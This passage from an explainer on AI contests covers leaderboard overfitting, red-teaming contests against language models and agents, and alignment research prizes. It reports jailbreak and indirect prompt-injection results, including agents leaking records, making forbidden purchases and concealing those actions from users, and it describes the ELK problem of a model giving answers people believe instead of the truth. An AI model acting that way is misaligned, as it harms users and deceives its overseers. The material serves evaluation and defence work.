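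AI safety organisers could similarly test tools for human reviewers. If a team enters software that helps people spot dangerous answers from a model, the organiser can give it to reviewers who have never met the team, so that a tool that works only when its inventor uses it will score badly.

### How a hidden test leaks

Software entrants can also prepare too closely for a test, even when the organiser never shows them the questions, because they can learn about the questions from their scores. If a team keeps each change that raises its score, after enough attempts it may have a program that suits those questions better than any others.

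Suppose an organiser draws *n* = 10,000 hidden questions at random from all the questions it cares about, and receives *k* = 1,000 submissions. Each submission's score will differ slightly from its true accuracy because the sample is finite. For any one submission, the chance that the two differ by more than *ε* is at most 2*e*^(−2*nε*²), which falls very quickly as *ε* grows.

If the entrants prepare all 1,000 submissions without seeing any scores, the organiser can multiply the chance of a large error in one score by 1,000 to bound the chance of a large error in any of them. Leaving out constants, the largest error is then about √(ln *k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test examples. With 10,000 examples, this is √(6.9/10,000), or about 0.03, so a measured accuracy of 80% would be wrong by about three percentage points at worst. Extra submissions add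 little to this error because it grows more slowly than the logarithm of their number.

The guarantee becomes much weaker if entrants use each score to choose their next submission. The error can then grow to about √(*k*/*n*), again leaving out constants. Here that is √(1,000/10,000), or about 32 percentage points, a bound too loose for most leaderboards to be useful. The error would be about the same if the 10,000 questions were split into 1,000 groups of ten and each submission were tested on its own group.

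An entrant can exploit this without reading the questions. Suppose each question has two possible answers. The entrant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, and each scores close to 50%, with a typical deviation of half a percentage point. The entrant then reverses all the answers in each set that scored below 50%, so every set is now slightly better than chance. Finally, the entrant answers each question by a majority vote of the 1,000 sets.

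Each adjusted set is right about 50.4% of the time, but the final submission, which combines 1,000 of them by vote, gets about 60% of the hidden questions right. It would get 50% on new questions. The best of the 1,000 random sets would have scored only about 51.6% on its own, so most of the false improvement comes from combining the scores.

### The Ladder

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a simple defence. The leaderboard shows an entrant's best score so far and updates it only if a new submission beats it by at least a fixed step. It also rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of that step.

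Suppose the step is one percentage point and the entrant's published best is 80%. A submission that scores 80.6% leaves the leaderboard at 80%, so the entrant does not learn that it was any better than the last one. One that scores 81.3% raises the leaderboard to 81%.

This works because the published score can change only a limited number of times. With a step of one percentage point, it can rise at most 100 times between 0% and 100%, however many submissions the entrant makes. Most submissions leave the score unchanged, which reveals very little. In the random-guessing attack, very few sets of guesses would beat the published best by a full point, so the entrant would normally identify only one or two useful sets and have almost nothing to combine in a vote.

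Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the error in the best published score then grows no faster than about (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), ignoring constants. For the same 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, this is about 0.12, which is larger than the 0.03 for entrants who ignore their scores but much smaller than 0.32. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, since the Ladder is not designed to report an accurate score for every submission.

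Honest entrants also learn less from the Ladder. A team that makes four real improvements of 0.3 points each may see no change in its reported score until the fourth. In Waymo's 2022 contest, the top two entries were 0.0018 apart and would have appeared tied with a step of 0.01. That might be fair if the difference was too small to matter, but the organiser would need another way to award the prize. The organiser must also know who is submitting for the Ladder to work, because an entrant with 50 accounts can collect 50 sets of feedback.

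### Little overfitting on Kaggle

It seems to be rare for entrants in ordinary competitions to adapt too closely to the test data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Kaggle usually divides its hidden test data in two. Entrants see their scores on one part throughout the contest, and the other part decides the final ranking. If entrants had adapted too closely to the first part, their scores should have dropped on the second.

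Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial drops, even though teams had submitted repeatedly. One of the co-authors was Hardt, who had earlier helped prove how badly a leaderboard could fail.

The difference has two plausible causes. Most entrants are trying to build a good model, and they start from similar methods that make many of the same mistakes, so they learn much less about the hidden questions from a thousand submissions than they would from a thousand random guesses. Kaggle's entrants also know that a second hidden set will decide the prize, so they have a reason not to chase small gains on the first. Entrants on a permanent leaderboard with only one hidden set don't have that reason.

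The finding is reassuring about repeated scoring, but it does not cover the kind of failure KAIST had with its drill bit. Kaggle's two sets usually come from the same source, as if DARPA had taken the practice and competition drills from the same box. A model can do equally well on both sets and still fail when the organiser changes the source. To test for that, organisers need new conditions as well as new questions.

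Organisers of security contests should also worry more about the worst case than Kaggle does, since some of their entrants are skilled at finding and exploiting leaks. For a contest on defending an email assistant, an organiser could use one set of attacks for a public leaderboard with coarse scores and another, used only once, to decide the prize. The organiser could get the second set from people who had no contact with whoever wrote the first, and run it on a different email program. Teams would then have to prepare for attacks in general. Even with hidden questions, an entrant that is an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

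### ARC Prize

ARC Prize uses several of these protections in its contests for AI reasoning systems. Its 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, and the entrant has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ between puzzles, so memorising old answers should not help much.

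The organisers used 120 hidden puzzles for the leaderboard during the contest and another 120 for the final ranking. Entrants submitted code, which ran on Kaggle's computers for at most 12 hours without internet access. These rules meant they could not send the puzzles to a larger model elsewhere, have a person solve them or win simply by spending more on computing.

The second set mattered because the contest attracted 15,154 submissions from 1,455 teams. With that many submissions and only 120 puzzles, √(*k*/*n*) is about 11, while accuracy can't exceed 1. The theory therefore provided no guarantee about scores on the first set if entrants adapted their submissions to those scores. The winning team, NVARC, solved 24% of the final set at a cost of about $0.20 per puzzle. Because that set was also small, sampling alone gives the score a standard error of about four percentage points.

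Commercial systems did much better without the same limits. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54% for a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at about $30 per puzzle. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. NVARC's result therefore showed what entrants could do with a small budget, but gave little indication of the limits of AI at the time.

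The commercial scores also came from a less secure test. Commercial models run on their developers' computers, so ARC Prize could not test them without sending the puzzles to those computers. It tested them on what it calls a "semi-private" set and kept the fully private set for code it could run offline.

Hiding the answers did not keep the general format out of training data either. ARC Prize represents each colour as a number, and it noticed that a Gemini model used the right colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not explained the code. The model had probably learned the code from public ARC puzzles, so the format was not new to it, but this does not mean it had seen the hidden answers.

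For 2026, ARC Prize added a different kind of test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. Entrants had already spent years preparing for grid puzzles, so another 120 of them would have had a familiar format even if the answers were hidden.

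## Running a red-teaming contest

The organiser of a red-teaming contest wants entrants to adapt to the model, because attackers outside the contest will watch it refuse, change their approach and try again. ARC Prize, by contrast, hides its puzzles so that entrants cannot adapt to them.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Testing a defence by replaying a fixed list of attacks that worked on older models takes fewer resources, but the results can be misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded only 2% of the time against one model that its developers had trained to ignore planted instructions, while adapted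 attacks worked on 96% of the same kind of task.

Some of this difference arises because the fixed test used one standard attack per task, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search program could make up to 800 tries. When the program succeeded, though, the median number of tries was below 100 in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and defence.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. At least one person broke each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program broke 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, since many people attempted each scenario and the program had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

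*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly argues that contests are most useful for models that already resist the known attacks, because a fixed test can reveal little more about them.

### The main contests

The 50-minute sessions at DEF CON in 2023 totalled roughly 1,700 hours of testing. Nasr and colleagues cite HackAPrompt, an online contest from the same year, among the evidence that skilled people find attacks that automated methods miss. Two members of the HackAPrompt team later organised the human contest for the paper by Nasr and colleagues.

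Most of the larger contests since then have targeted agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. Gray Swan, a security company, and UK AISI ran the biggest one of 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest's 44 scenarios, in which agents could leak medical records or make forbidden purchases. Late that year, Gray Swan held another contest on indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack in the imagined email contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results.

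| Contest | Participants | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid test of its classifiers, reported in 2025 | 183 | Over 3,000 hours | Nobody met the winning condition |
| Anthropic's public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 | Over 300,000 interactions | Four people passed all eight levels |
| Gray Swan and UK AISI agent contest, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | About 62,000 successes against 22 models |
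| Gray Swan prompt injection contest, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 successes against 13 models |

In OpenAI's 2025 Kaggle contest on its model gpt-oss-20b, entrants sent written findings to a jury instead of collecting as many successes as possible. Durner, one of the prize winners, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the contest drew more than 600 submissions and that fifteen teams presented their work at a closing symposium. This format suits weaknesses that take several pages to explain, but it gives no success rate.

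Gray Swan repeated its prompt injection contest five times between the start of 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, one of the companies whose models take part. In October it launched its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that new scenarios were to appear each week until 2 November.

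### Which models to include

Although a contest with one model can help its developer, including several models lets everyone compare them. The models' reputations can distort this comparison, because participants may prefer to attack a famous company's model or assume that a particular one is weak. Gray Swan therefore hid the models' names. In the late 2025 contest, each participant saw the models listed alphabetically under a different set of random names, so the model at the top of the list varied.

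Hidden names also make it easier to recruit developers. The agent contest included several models that were not yet on the market. Gray Swan (2025) kept seven of the 22 models anonymous in its published results because their developers asked it to. Those developers got their data, but customers choosing between models learned nothing about those seven.

All the models should be available from the first day. OpenAI's o3 was added to the agent contest late and received about 14,000 attempts, while most of the others received more than 70,000. The 2.5% success rate of attacks on o3 is hard to compare with the rates for the other models, because its attackers had already practiced on other models for weeks.

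The organiser also has to decide whether to test a model alone or the product customers use, which often includes filters that block suspicious inputs or outputs. Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to switch these filters off, and let attackers see the whole conversation before writing. The researchers therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to a single message. The results are an upper bound only in the sense that the conditions favoured the attackers. A more skilled group, or the same group with three more months, might have had a higher success rate.

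An agent that can use real tools may also do damage during the test. Gray Swan runs its agents in simulated environments and monitors them for signs of escape. According to Kahn, Gray Swan's rules require a person to be in control of each agent, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent is barred from future contests. Tests of models without safeguards take place in private, with vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements.

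### What counts as a break

Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that screen what goes into and comes out of a model, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To test them, it gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a method that would get the model to answer all ten in detail. After two months, nobody had found one.

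Willison (2025) was disappointed by this condition, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Someone trying to build a weapon probably needs answers to a series of questions, which is a good reason to pay most for a universal jailbreak, but not a reason to ignore partial ones. If nobody got all ten answers, the best participant could have gotten nine or none, and those results would call for very different responses.

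Anthropic ran the public demonstration with the bug-bounty company HackerOne in February 2025. It arranged eight questions as levels, so partial progress was visible. The classifiers held for five days, and then four people got through all eight levels. Anthropic judged that only one of them had found a truly universal jailbreak, so the demonstration produced either four breaks or one, depending on the definition.

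For agents, an organiser can define a break as a particular action, such as sending a file to the wrong person. In most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues also required that the agent's final reply not reveal what had happened. The second requirement is realistic, because a user who notices the harmful action may be able to stop it, but it also makes the models look safer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met both conditions in 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met both in 0.5% and took the harmful action about four times as often.

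The choice of denominator matters as much. Participants in that contest could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it seemed to work. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Results can also be counted by behaviour. Participants got Claude Opus 4.5 to produce 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once, even though its attack success rate was only 0.5%, and they got Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce all 37. An organiser should publish all of these figures, because a sponsor will otherwise quote the lowest.

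To catch models that score well by refusing everything, the agent contest set aside $10,000 for people who found harmless requests that models wrongly refused. The Decoder (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly blocked an additional 0.38% of harmless requests and increased computing costs by 23.7%. Some other defences reduce usefulness far more. When Nasr and colleagues added one commercial detector to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 74% to 39%.

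### Who judges

People can't read 1.8 million attempts, so automated judges have to score most of them. These judges also return a result within seconds, which helps entrants improve their attacks. In the agent contest, UK AISI and its American counterpart calibrated the automated judges and ruled on appeals. Neither sells a model, so they had no commercial reason to reject a valid attack.

Automated judges sometimes count failed attacks as successes and successful attacks as failures. Nasr and colleagues found cases where their automated judge had failed, and asked people to decide appeals. They also saw an automated attacker raise its score without exposing a weakness in the defence, so they checked its successes by hand.

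Appeals correct only one kind of judging mistake, because participants have a reason to complain when a valid attack is rejected but not when an invalid one earns them money. The reported number of successful attacks will therefore tend to be too high. To estimate by how much, the organiser can have people check a random sample of accepted attacks. If they reject 10 out of 200, about 5% of all accepted attacks are probably invalid.

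The organiser should also run each paid attack several times. Models give varying answers to the same input, and Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks often failed when repeated on the same model. An attack that works one time in ten still reveals a weakness, but a developer will want to know that it doesn't work every time.

Sponsors should have as little influence on the scoring as possible. Anthropic proposed the late 2025 contest, its staff helped to write the paper, and its model had the best result. Hidden names and automated checks left little room for favouritism in the judging. The choice of scenarios is harder to protect, because a company could suggest tasks like those it has trained on, even unintentionally. That is one more reason to let an independent panel choose the scenarios.

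### How many attempts to allow

If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 63%.

A low success rate is less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can try repeatedly. By the formula, an attacker would need eight independent attempts for a better than even chance of success at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, and 139 at Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 is much harder to break, but a patient person could make 139 attempts in a day or two, and a program could make them in minutes.

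The formula can't reliably predict what will happen because real attempts are not independent, partly because some behaviours are much harder to produce than others. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, or 324 for each of the 37 behaviours if participants spread them evenly. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, participants should have produced about 30 of the behaviours (80%), but they produced only 13. Most of the successes must have come from a few weak points, while hundreds of attempts failed to produce other behaviours.

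People also learn from their failures and reuse what works, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against several models came faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because someone had found a good method and applied it repeatedly. But an attacker can get stuck on a bad idea, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed. The search program in *The Attacker Moves Second* usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, even though it could make 800.

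The success rate per attempt also depends on who is trying. On one task in the human contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% succeeded with a filter added. The increase more likely came from different people taking part, or from the same people getting better at attacking the model, than from the filter making the model easier to attack.

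Time limits affect what a contest can find. A 50-minute session like the ones at DEF CON will turn up weaknesses that a newcomer can find quickly, whereas Anthropic's paid participants spent an average of 16 hours each. In a 2026 contest held by Singapore's government, participants needed 1.09 hours to succeed at one task in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer (IMDA, 2026). A 50-minute session would have ended about 15 minutes before they succeeded in English.

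If an organiser caps submissions, as DARPA did in its underground search, it should still record the attempts and hours behind every success. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, goes further by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to break each of four models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would each cost under $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A dollar figure is easier to use than a success rate because a company can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain.

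### What an unbroken model shows

When nobody breaks a model, the organiser learns only that the amount of effort contestants made was not enough to break it. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

Anthropic's two tests illustrate the difference. After the paid test, the company could truthfully report that 183 people had spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. That result did not show that the approach was unbreakable, and someone found a universal jailbreak within a week of the public demonstration. The two tests used different questions, so the later jailbreak does not mean that the first group was careless.

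The first result was still useful. A safeguard that takes skilled people thousands of hours to defeat will stop most people who would misuse a model, and the demonstration's 339 participants needed more than 300,000 interactions to produce four complete passes. A company can reasonably claim that such a safeguard makes attacks harder. To claim more, it needs other protections that still work after someone gets past the safeguard.

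### What to pay for

Paying for each success is simple, but it rewards people for attacking whatever is easiest. In the agent contest, each break took about 15 attempts on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and about 68 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, but both counted the same. The contest limited this problem by counting only one break per participant for each behaviour on each model, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. Participants who had finished with the weak models could then score only by moving on to the strong ones. This may be why Claude received more attempts than Llama (110,089 compared with 76,228).

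The contest's $171,800 was divided among several goals:

- $86,000 for the participants with the most breaks.
- $45,000 in three equal pools, shared among all the breaks in each period. If a period had 3,000 breaks, each was worth $5.
- $25,800 for the first person to break every behaviour in a round on a given model.
- $10,000 for finding harmless requests that models refused.
- $5,000 for newcomers, with $100 for each of the first 50 to succeed.

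Prizes went to 161 people, and the top ten took about 31% of the money. The person who earned the most, $9,262, came only fourth on the main leaderboard, so the smaller prizes did reward different strengths. The main leaderboard worked less well at the top, where the first five people all had 924 breaks. This suggests that they had run out of things to break, and the organisers had to separate them by speed.

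The limit of one break per behaviour and model does not stop people from reusing the same idea across behaviours and models. In the late 2025 contest, one participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, covering 21 behaviours and nine models. The organisers' software removed only exact copies. Under the agent contest's rules, this one idea could have earned dozens of payments.

Duplicates can also mislead a developer who trains a model on the results. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of a small model on each collection, then tested both copies with new attacks on 40 difficult tasks. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The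 larger collection seems to have contained more rewordings of the same few tricks.

A gap of eight tasks could be luck, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups tested. The researchers also built an attack tool that earned an extra reward for using a technique it had not used before. Agents trained on its attacks resisted standard attacks almost completely, but an attacker that kept rewriting its attack for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the difficult tasks. These results come from programs, but human participants have the same incentive to reword old attacks if those earn as much as new ones.

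Paying only for new kinds of flaw encourages people to explore, but someone has to decide what is new. Under the rule suggested earlier, two attacks are the same if a single fix stops both, which may be impossible to judge until a developer has tried the fix. The organiser could pay part of the reward immediately and the rest once the fix has been tried.

Paying by severity encourages people to spend weeks on one serious problem. OpenAI now offers nearly $172,000 for an exceptional critical flaw (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). One such reward would equal the agent contest's entire prize fund. Few newcomers will compete for it, and people may not bother to report minor flaws. The company that pays also has a financial reason to call a flaw minor, so an outsider should rate disputed cases.

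| Payment for | What it encourages | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each success | Many quick breaks, mostly of weak models | Duplicates |
| Each new kind of flaw | Trying unfamiliar approaches | Disputes over what is new |
| Severity | Long work on serious flaws | Minor flaws go unreported |
| The first break | Speed | Little reason to continue once someone has won |
| The shortest successful attack | Refining an attack that already works | Little variety |

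Nasr and colleagues used the last of these, paying $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge and larger prizes for the best overall scores. For most contests, a sensible mixture would be a small flat payment for a participant's first few breaks, to bring people in, with most of the money going to new kinds of flaw, and more for serious ones. Breaking a strong model should also earn more, partly because it is more informative. Dziemian and colleagues selected 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, and these worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the selected attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 model worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

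### Whether to use people or programs

Contests are a cheap way to get many attempts. The agent contest's prizes came to less than ten cents per attempt, not counting staff, computing and judging. Those expenses can exceed the prizes, as DARPA found in 2005.

Contests also reach people a company would not think to hire. Kahn reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Singapore's results in Khmer suggest that a team working only in English could miss weaknesses that a speaker of another language would find immediately. Because the participants all attack the same models, developers and governments can share one dataset instead of each collecting their own.

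This supply of people may not last. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company has worked hard to keep its online community at about 15,000 people, and has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to keep them coming.

Companies have also begun to build programs that attack their own models. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes an in-house system that attacks OpenAI's models so that the company can strengthen them. A program can test every new version overnight, without a prize or an announcement. But outsiders can't check what it missed, and it can keep finding the same thing, as in the experiment that Zorz describes. A developer could use programs for routine testing and save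 the contest for versions that the programs no longer break. Participants would then spend less time, and the sponsor less money, on weaknesses that a program could have found.

### When to disclose and who has to fix the problem

In the agent contest, participants had to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the event, and the sponsoring companies received all of them. After the late 2025 contest, each company received only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download, while UK AISI and CAISI received every attack. The public got 95 attacks on a Qwen model, none of which had worked on any closed model.

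This caution seems justified, because an attack on one company's model often works on another's. A developer that fixes its own model in a week and then publishes the attack may expose competitors that have not heard of it. The waiting period should therefore start when every affected developer has received the report. The organiser should identify those developers by testing successful attacks on the other models.

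Open-weight models need a different rule. OpenAI can't recall the copies of gpt-oss-20b that people have downloaded, so keeping a weakness secret protects their users only until someone else finds it, while publishing it at least warns them. But Durner notes that one team's findings in the Kaggle contest also applied to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, so even a contest on an open model needs a period of private reporting before publication.

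The agent contest's rules limited how long participants had to keep quiet about the flaws they found, but gave developers no deadline for fixing them. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge made repair part of the task. In its August 2025 final, described in *SoK* (2026), seven teams' systems had to find and patch flaws in 53 ordinary software projects. Participants in a red-teaming contest usually can't patch a model themselves, because only the developer can retrain it or change its filters.

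The organiser can make repair a condition of sponsorship. Before the contest starts, each developer would name the people responsible for fixes, agree to respond to serious reports within a set time, and let the organiser test the repaired model. That test should include new attacks as well as the original ones, since a developer can block the original attacks without removing the weakness. The test would not show whether a fix will carry over to the developer's next model.

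Participants will also keep finding weaknesses after the contest closes, so they need somewhere to report them. When one of Anthropic's bounty programmes ended in May 2025, the company moved the participants to a new one for its next model. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for the most dangerous uses, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

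## Running a prize for alignment research

An organiser can check a jailbreak by running it again, but someone has to read an essay on how to align future AI systems and judge whether it is any good. frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that some safety research produces a number anyone can verify, such as how well a model resists jailbreaks. Nobody has such a number for whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Since 2017, several funders have offered prizes for ideas about questions like this.

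### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev offered $5,000 for new ideas about aligning AI systems smarter than people. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded the prize. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) set few rules. Entries had to be new and public, but they could be any length and could be technical, philosophical or strategic. People who entered early might get feedback in time to improve their work. The organisers said that they would judge subjectively and that Christiano would make the final decision. They encouraged professional alignment researchers to enter.

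Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement*, reported over 40 entries and tripled the prize money. Three more rounds followed.

| Round | Period | Entries | Winners | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November to December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | About $375 |
| 2 | January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | April to June 2018 | 12 (participants) | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
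| 4 | July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

*2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, by NunoSempere, gives the total prize money as $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000. The individual prizes in the organisers' announcements also add up to $60,000, so that total is almost certainly right.

By the last round, the average entry earned more than five times as much as in the first, and 40% of entries won something, up from about 15%. If people had entered mainly for the money, these better returns should have brought some of them back, and one reader argued at the time that the number of entries would level off for this reason. But potential entrants couldn't know the averages in advance. In each round after the first, they saw a guaranteed pool of $10,000 and a first prize of at least $5,000.

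After the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) wondered whether two and a half months was too short. They gave entrants until the end of the year and asked for only one entry each, but got ten entries.

The organizers then ended the prize, saying that participation had slowed from round to round and that it was not worth continuing in its current form. Slepnev, who had suggested stopping, thought nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He saw prestige as a stronger incentive, but a prize with fewer entries carries less prestige, which puts off more people. He expected that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. He also admitted that running a project that wasn't growing was no fun.

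Slepnev also thought that novelty had attracted many of the entrants in the first rounds. Readers had other explanations. One entrant thought that newcomers had seen how polished the winning entries were and given up. Another reader had lost interest because the money seemed to go to established people who would have done the work anyway. A third looked through the winners and found none with a full-time project outside alignment, except those whose financial support left them free to enter. Alexander Turner, who won $2,500 in the third round, replied that he had developed his idea by working on it five to ten hours a week, alongside his coursework and research on designing molecules.

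### Rewarding work that was already under way

The top prize in the second round, $5,000, went to a 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. A reader of Mowshowitz and Slepnev's second *Announcement* (2018) objected that the paper was already in progress, so the prize could not have caused it and the money was wasted if the goal was to get more work done.

Christiano replied that he wanted people who do good alignment work to reliably have plenty of money. Excluding work that would have happened anyway would save him some money, but it would also push every winner to make it look as if the work had happened because of the prize. Others added that a prize builds prestige only if people trust the judges to reward the most useful work.

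That is a good reason to keep the question out of the rules. But a funder choosing between a prize and a grant still needs an answer, and could ask the winners after paying them, when they have less reason to exaggerate.

Some winners said the prize had mattered. Scott Garrabrant took first prize in the first round for a post on the different forms of Goodhart's law. The post had been in his drafts folder for months, about a fifth written, and he said he probably would not have finished it without the prize. He also credited the prize with getting him to write the posts that followed. He won again in the second round and shared a first prize in the fourth. Vanessa Kosoy, who was usually reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem, said that without the prize she probably would not have written the research agenda that won $7,500 in the third round, or would have written it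 much later.

These accounts come from winners, and people the prize didn't motivate had less reason to comment. One person did say they had thought about writing more for the prize but didn't.

Some defenders of the prize thought the organisers had given up too early. One argued that in a field where a few people produce most of the good work, the first year's money will go to them. Others will spend months catching up only if they expect the prize to still be there when they finish. On this view, the organisers should have committed to several years at the start. Slepnev instead concluded from the same discussion that the money would do more good by bringing people into the field. He wrote that beginners need steady, gradual rewards, so the funding probably should not be a competition at all. Other commenters warned that mentors would be scarce, because the people able to teach were already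 the busiest.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC, no relation to ARC Prize) asked for solutions to one problem, which it calls eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Suppose that an AI system guards a diamond and has learned to predict what a security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, so the camera still shows a diamond and the owners are fooled. The system may contain the information that the diamond is gone, since it had to work out what the thief would do in order to predict the picture. The owners want to ask it whether the diamond is still there and get a truthful answer.

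The obvious approach, training the system on questions whose answers people already know, does not ensure honest answers. The system can do well by reporting the information it has or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. If people are right about all 1,000 training questions, both methods get a perfect score, so training does not favor the honest one. The methods give different answers only when people are mistaken, which is when the owners most need the truth.

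In the contest, an entrant proposed a way to train the system, and ARC looked for a counterexample, a possible world in which the method would produce a system that gives the answers people already believe. If an entrant suggested favouring the simplest system that answers the training questions correctly, ARC could describe a world in which people's model of the world is much simpler than the system's, so that imitating people is simpler than translating from the system's own model. If the entrant instead favoured the system that needs the least computing, ARC could describe a world in which imitating people also takes less computing.

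ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features that such a world might have. An entry did not have to solve the problem, but it had to handle all nine features or explain why some were impossible or inconsistent. ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that could be defeated only by a new counterexample, and up to $50,000 for a promising idea that it had not considered. It would also pay for ideas that came with new counterexamples or clarified some part of the problem. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea, with credit, alongside a counterexample that later entries had to address.

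These rules gave entrants much more guidance than a request for "novel ideas about AI alignment" did. Entrants could check a draft against the list, or send ARC an outline and get a short verdict on whether it was likely to qualify. One commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* had sent in two rough ideas, and ARC thought that existing counterexamples covered both. ARC still awarded prizes at its own discretion and warned that the "rules of the game" were not fully precise.

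ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that by mid-January ARC had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000. ARC received 197 proposals in all and awarded 32 main prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. More than a quarter of the proposals earned something. The main prizes averaged about $7,800, and none was for $50,000.

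ARC's contest drew about twice as many entries in two months as the AI Alignment Prize had in four rounds. It also paid over four times as much in total, and the field had grown since 2018, so it is hard to tell how much the format helped. The contest did not solve the problem, and ARC continued to work on it afterwards. ARC had said a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, but the number of prizes doesn't show how many did.

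### Prizes with something to measure

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran in 2022 and 2023, depended less on the judges' opinions. It asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, as evidence of problems that might grow with model size. The organisers could test each task on models of different sizes, although people still had to decide whether the task mattered. They offered a grand prize of $100,000 and second prizes of $20,000, but nobody won either. They awarded third prizes of $5,000 to 11 of the 99 entries.

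In one of these tasks, models read about a bet, with its odds and its result, and judged whether taking it had been the right decision. Larger models were more likely to call a bad bet wise because it had paid off. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried the 11 winning tasks on still larger models. Performance kept getting worse on only four of them, and on six it fell and then rose. GPT-4 later answered all the questions about bets correctly.

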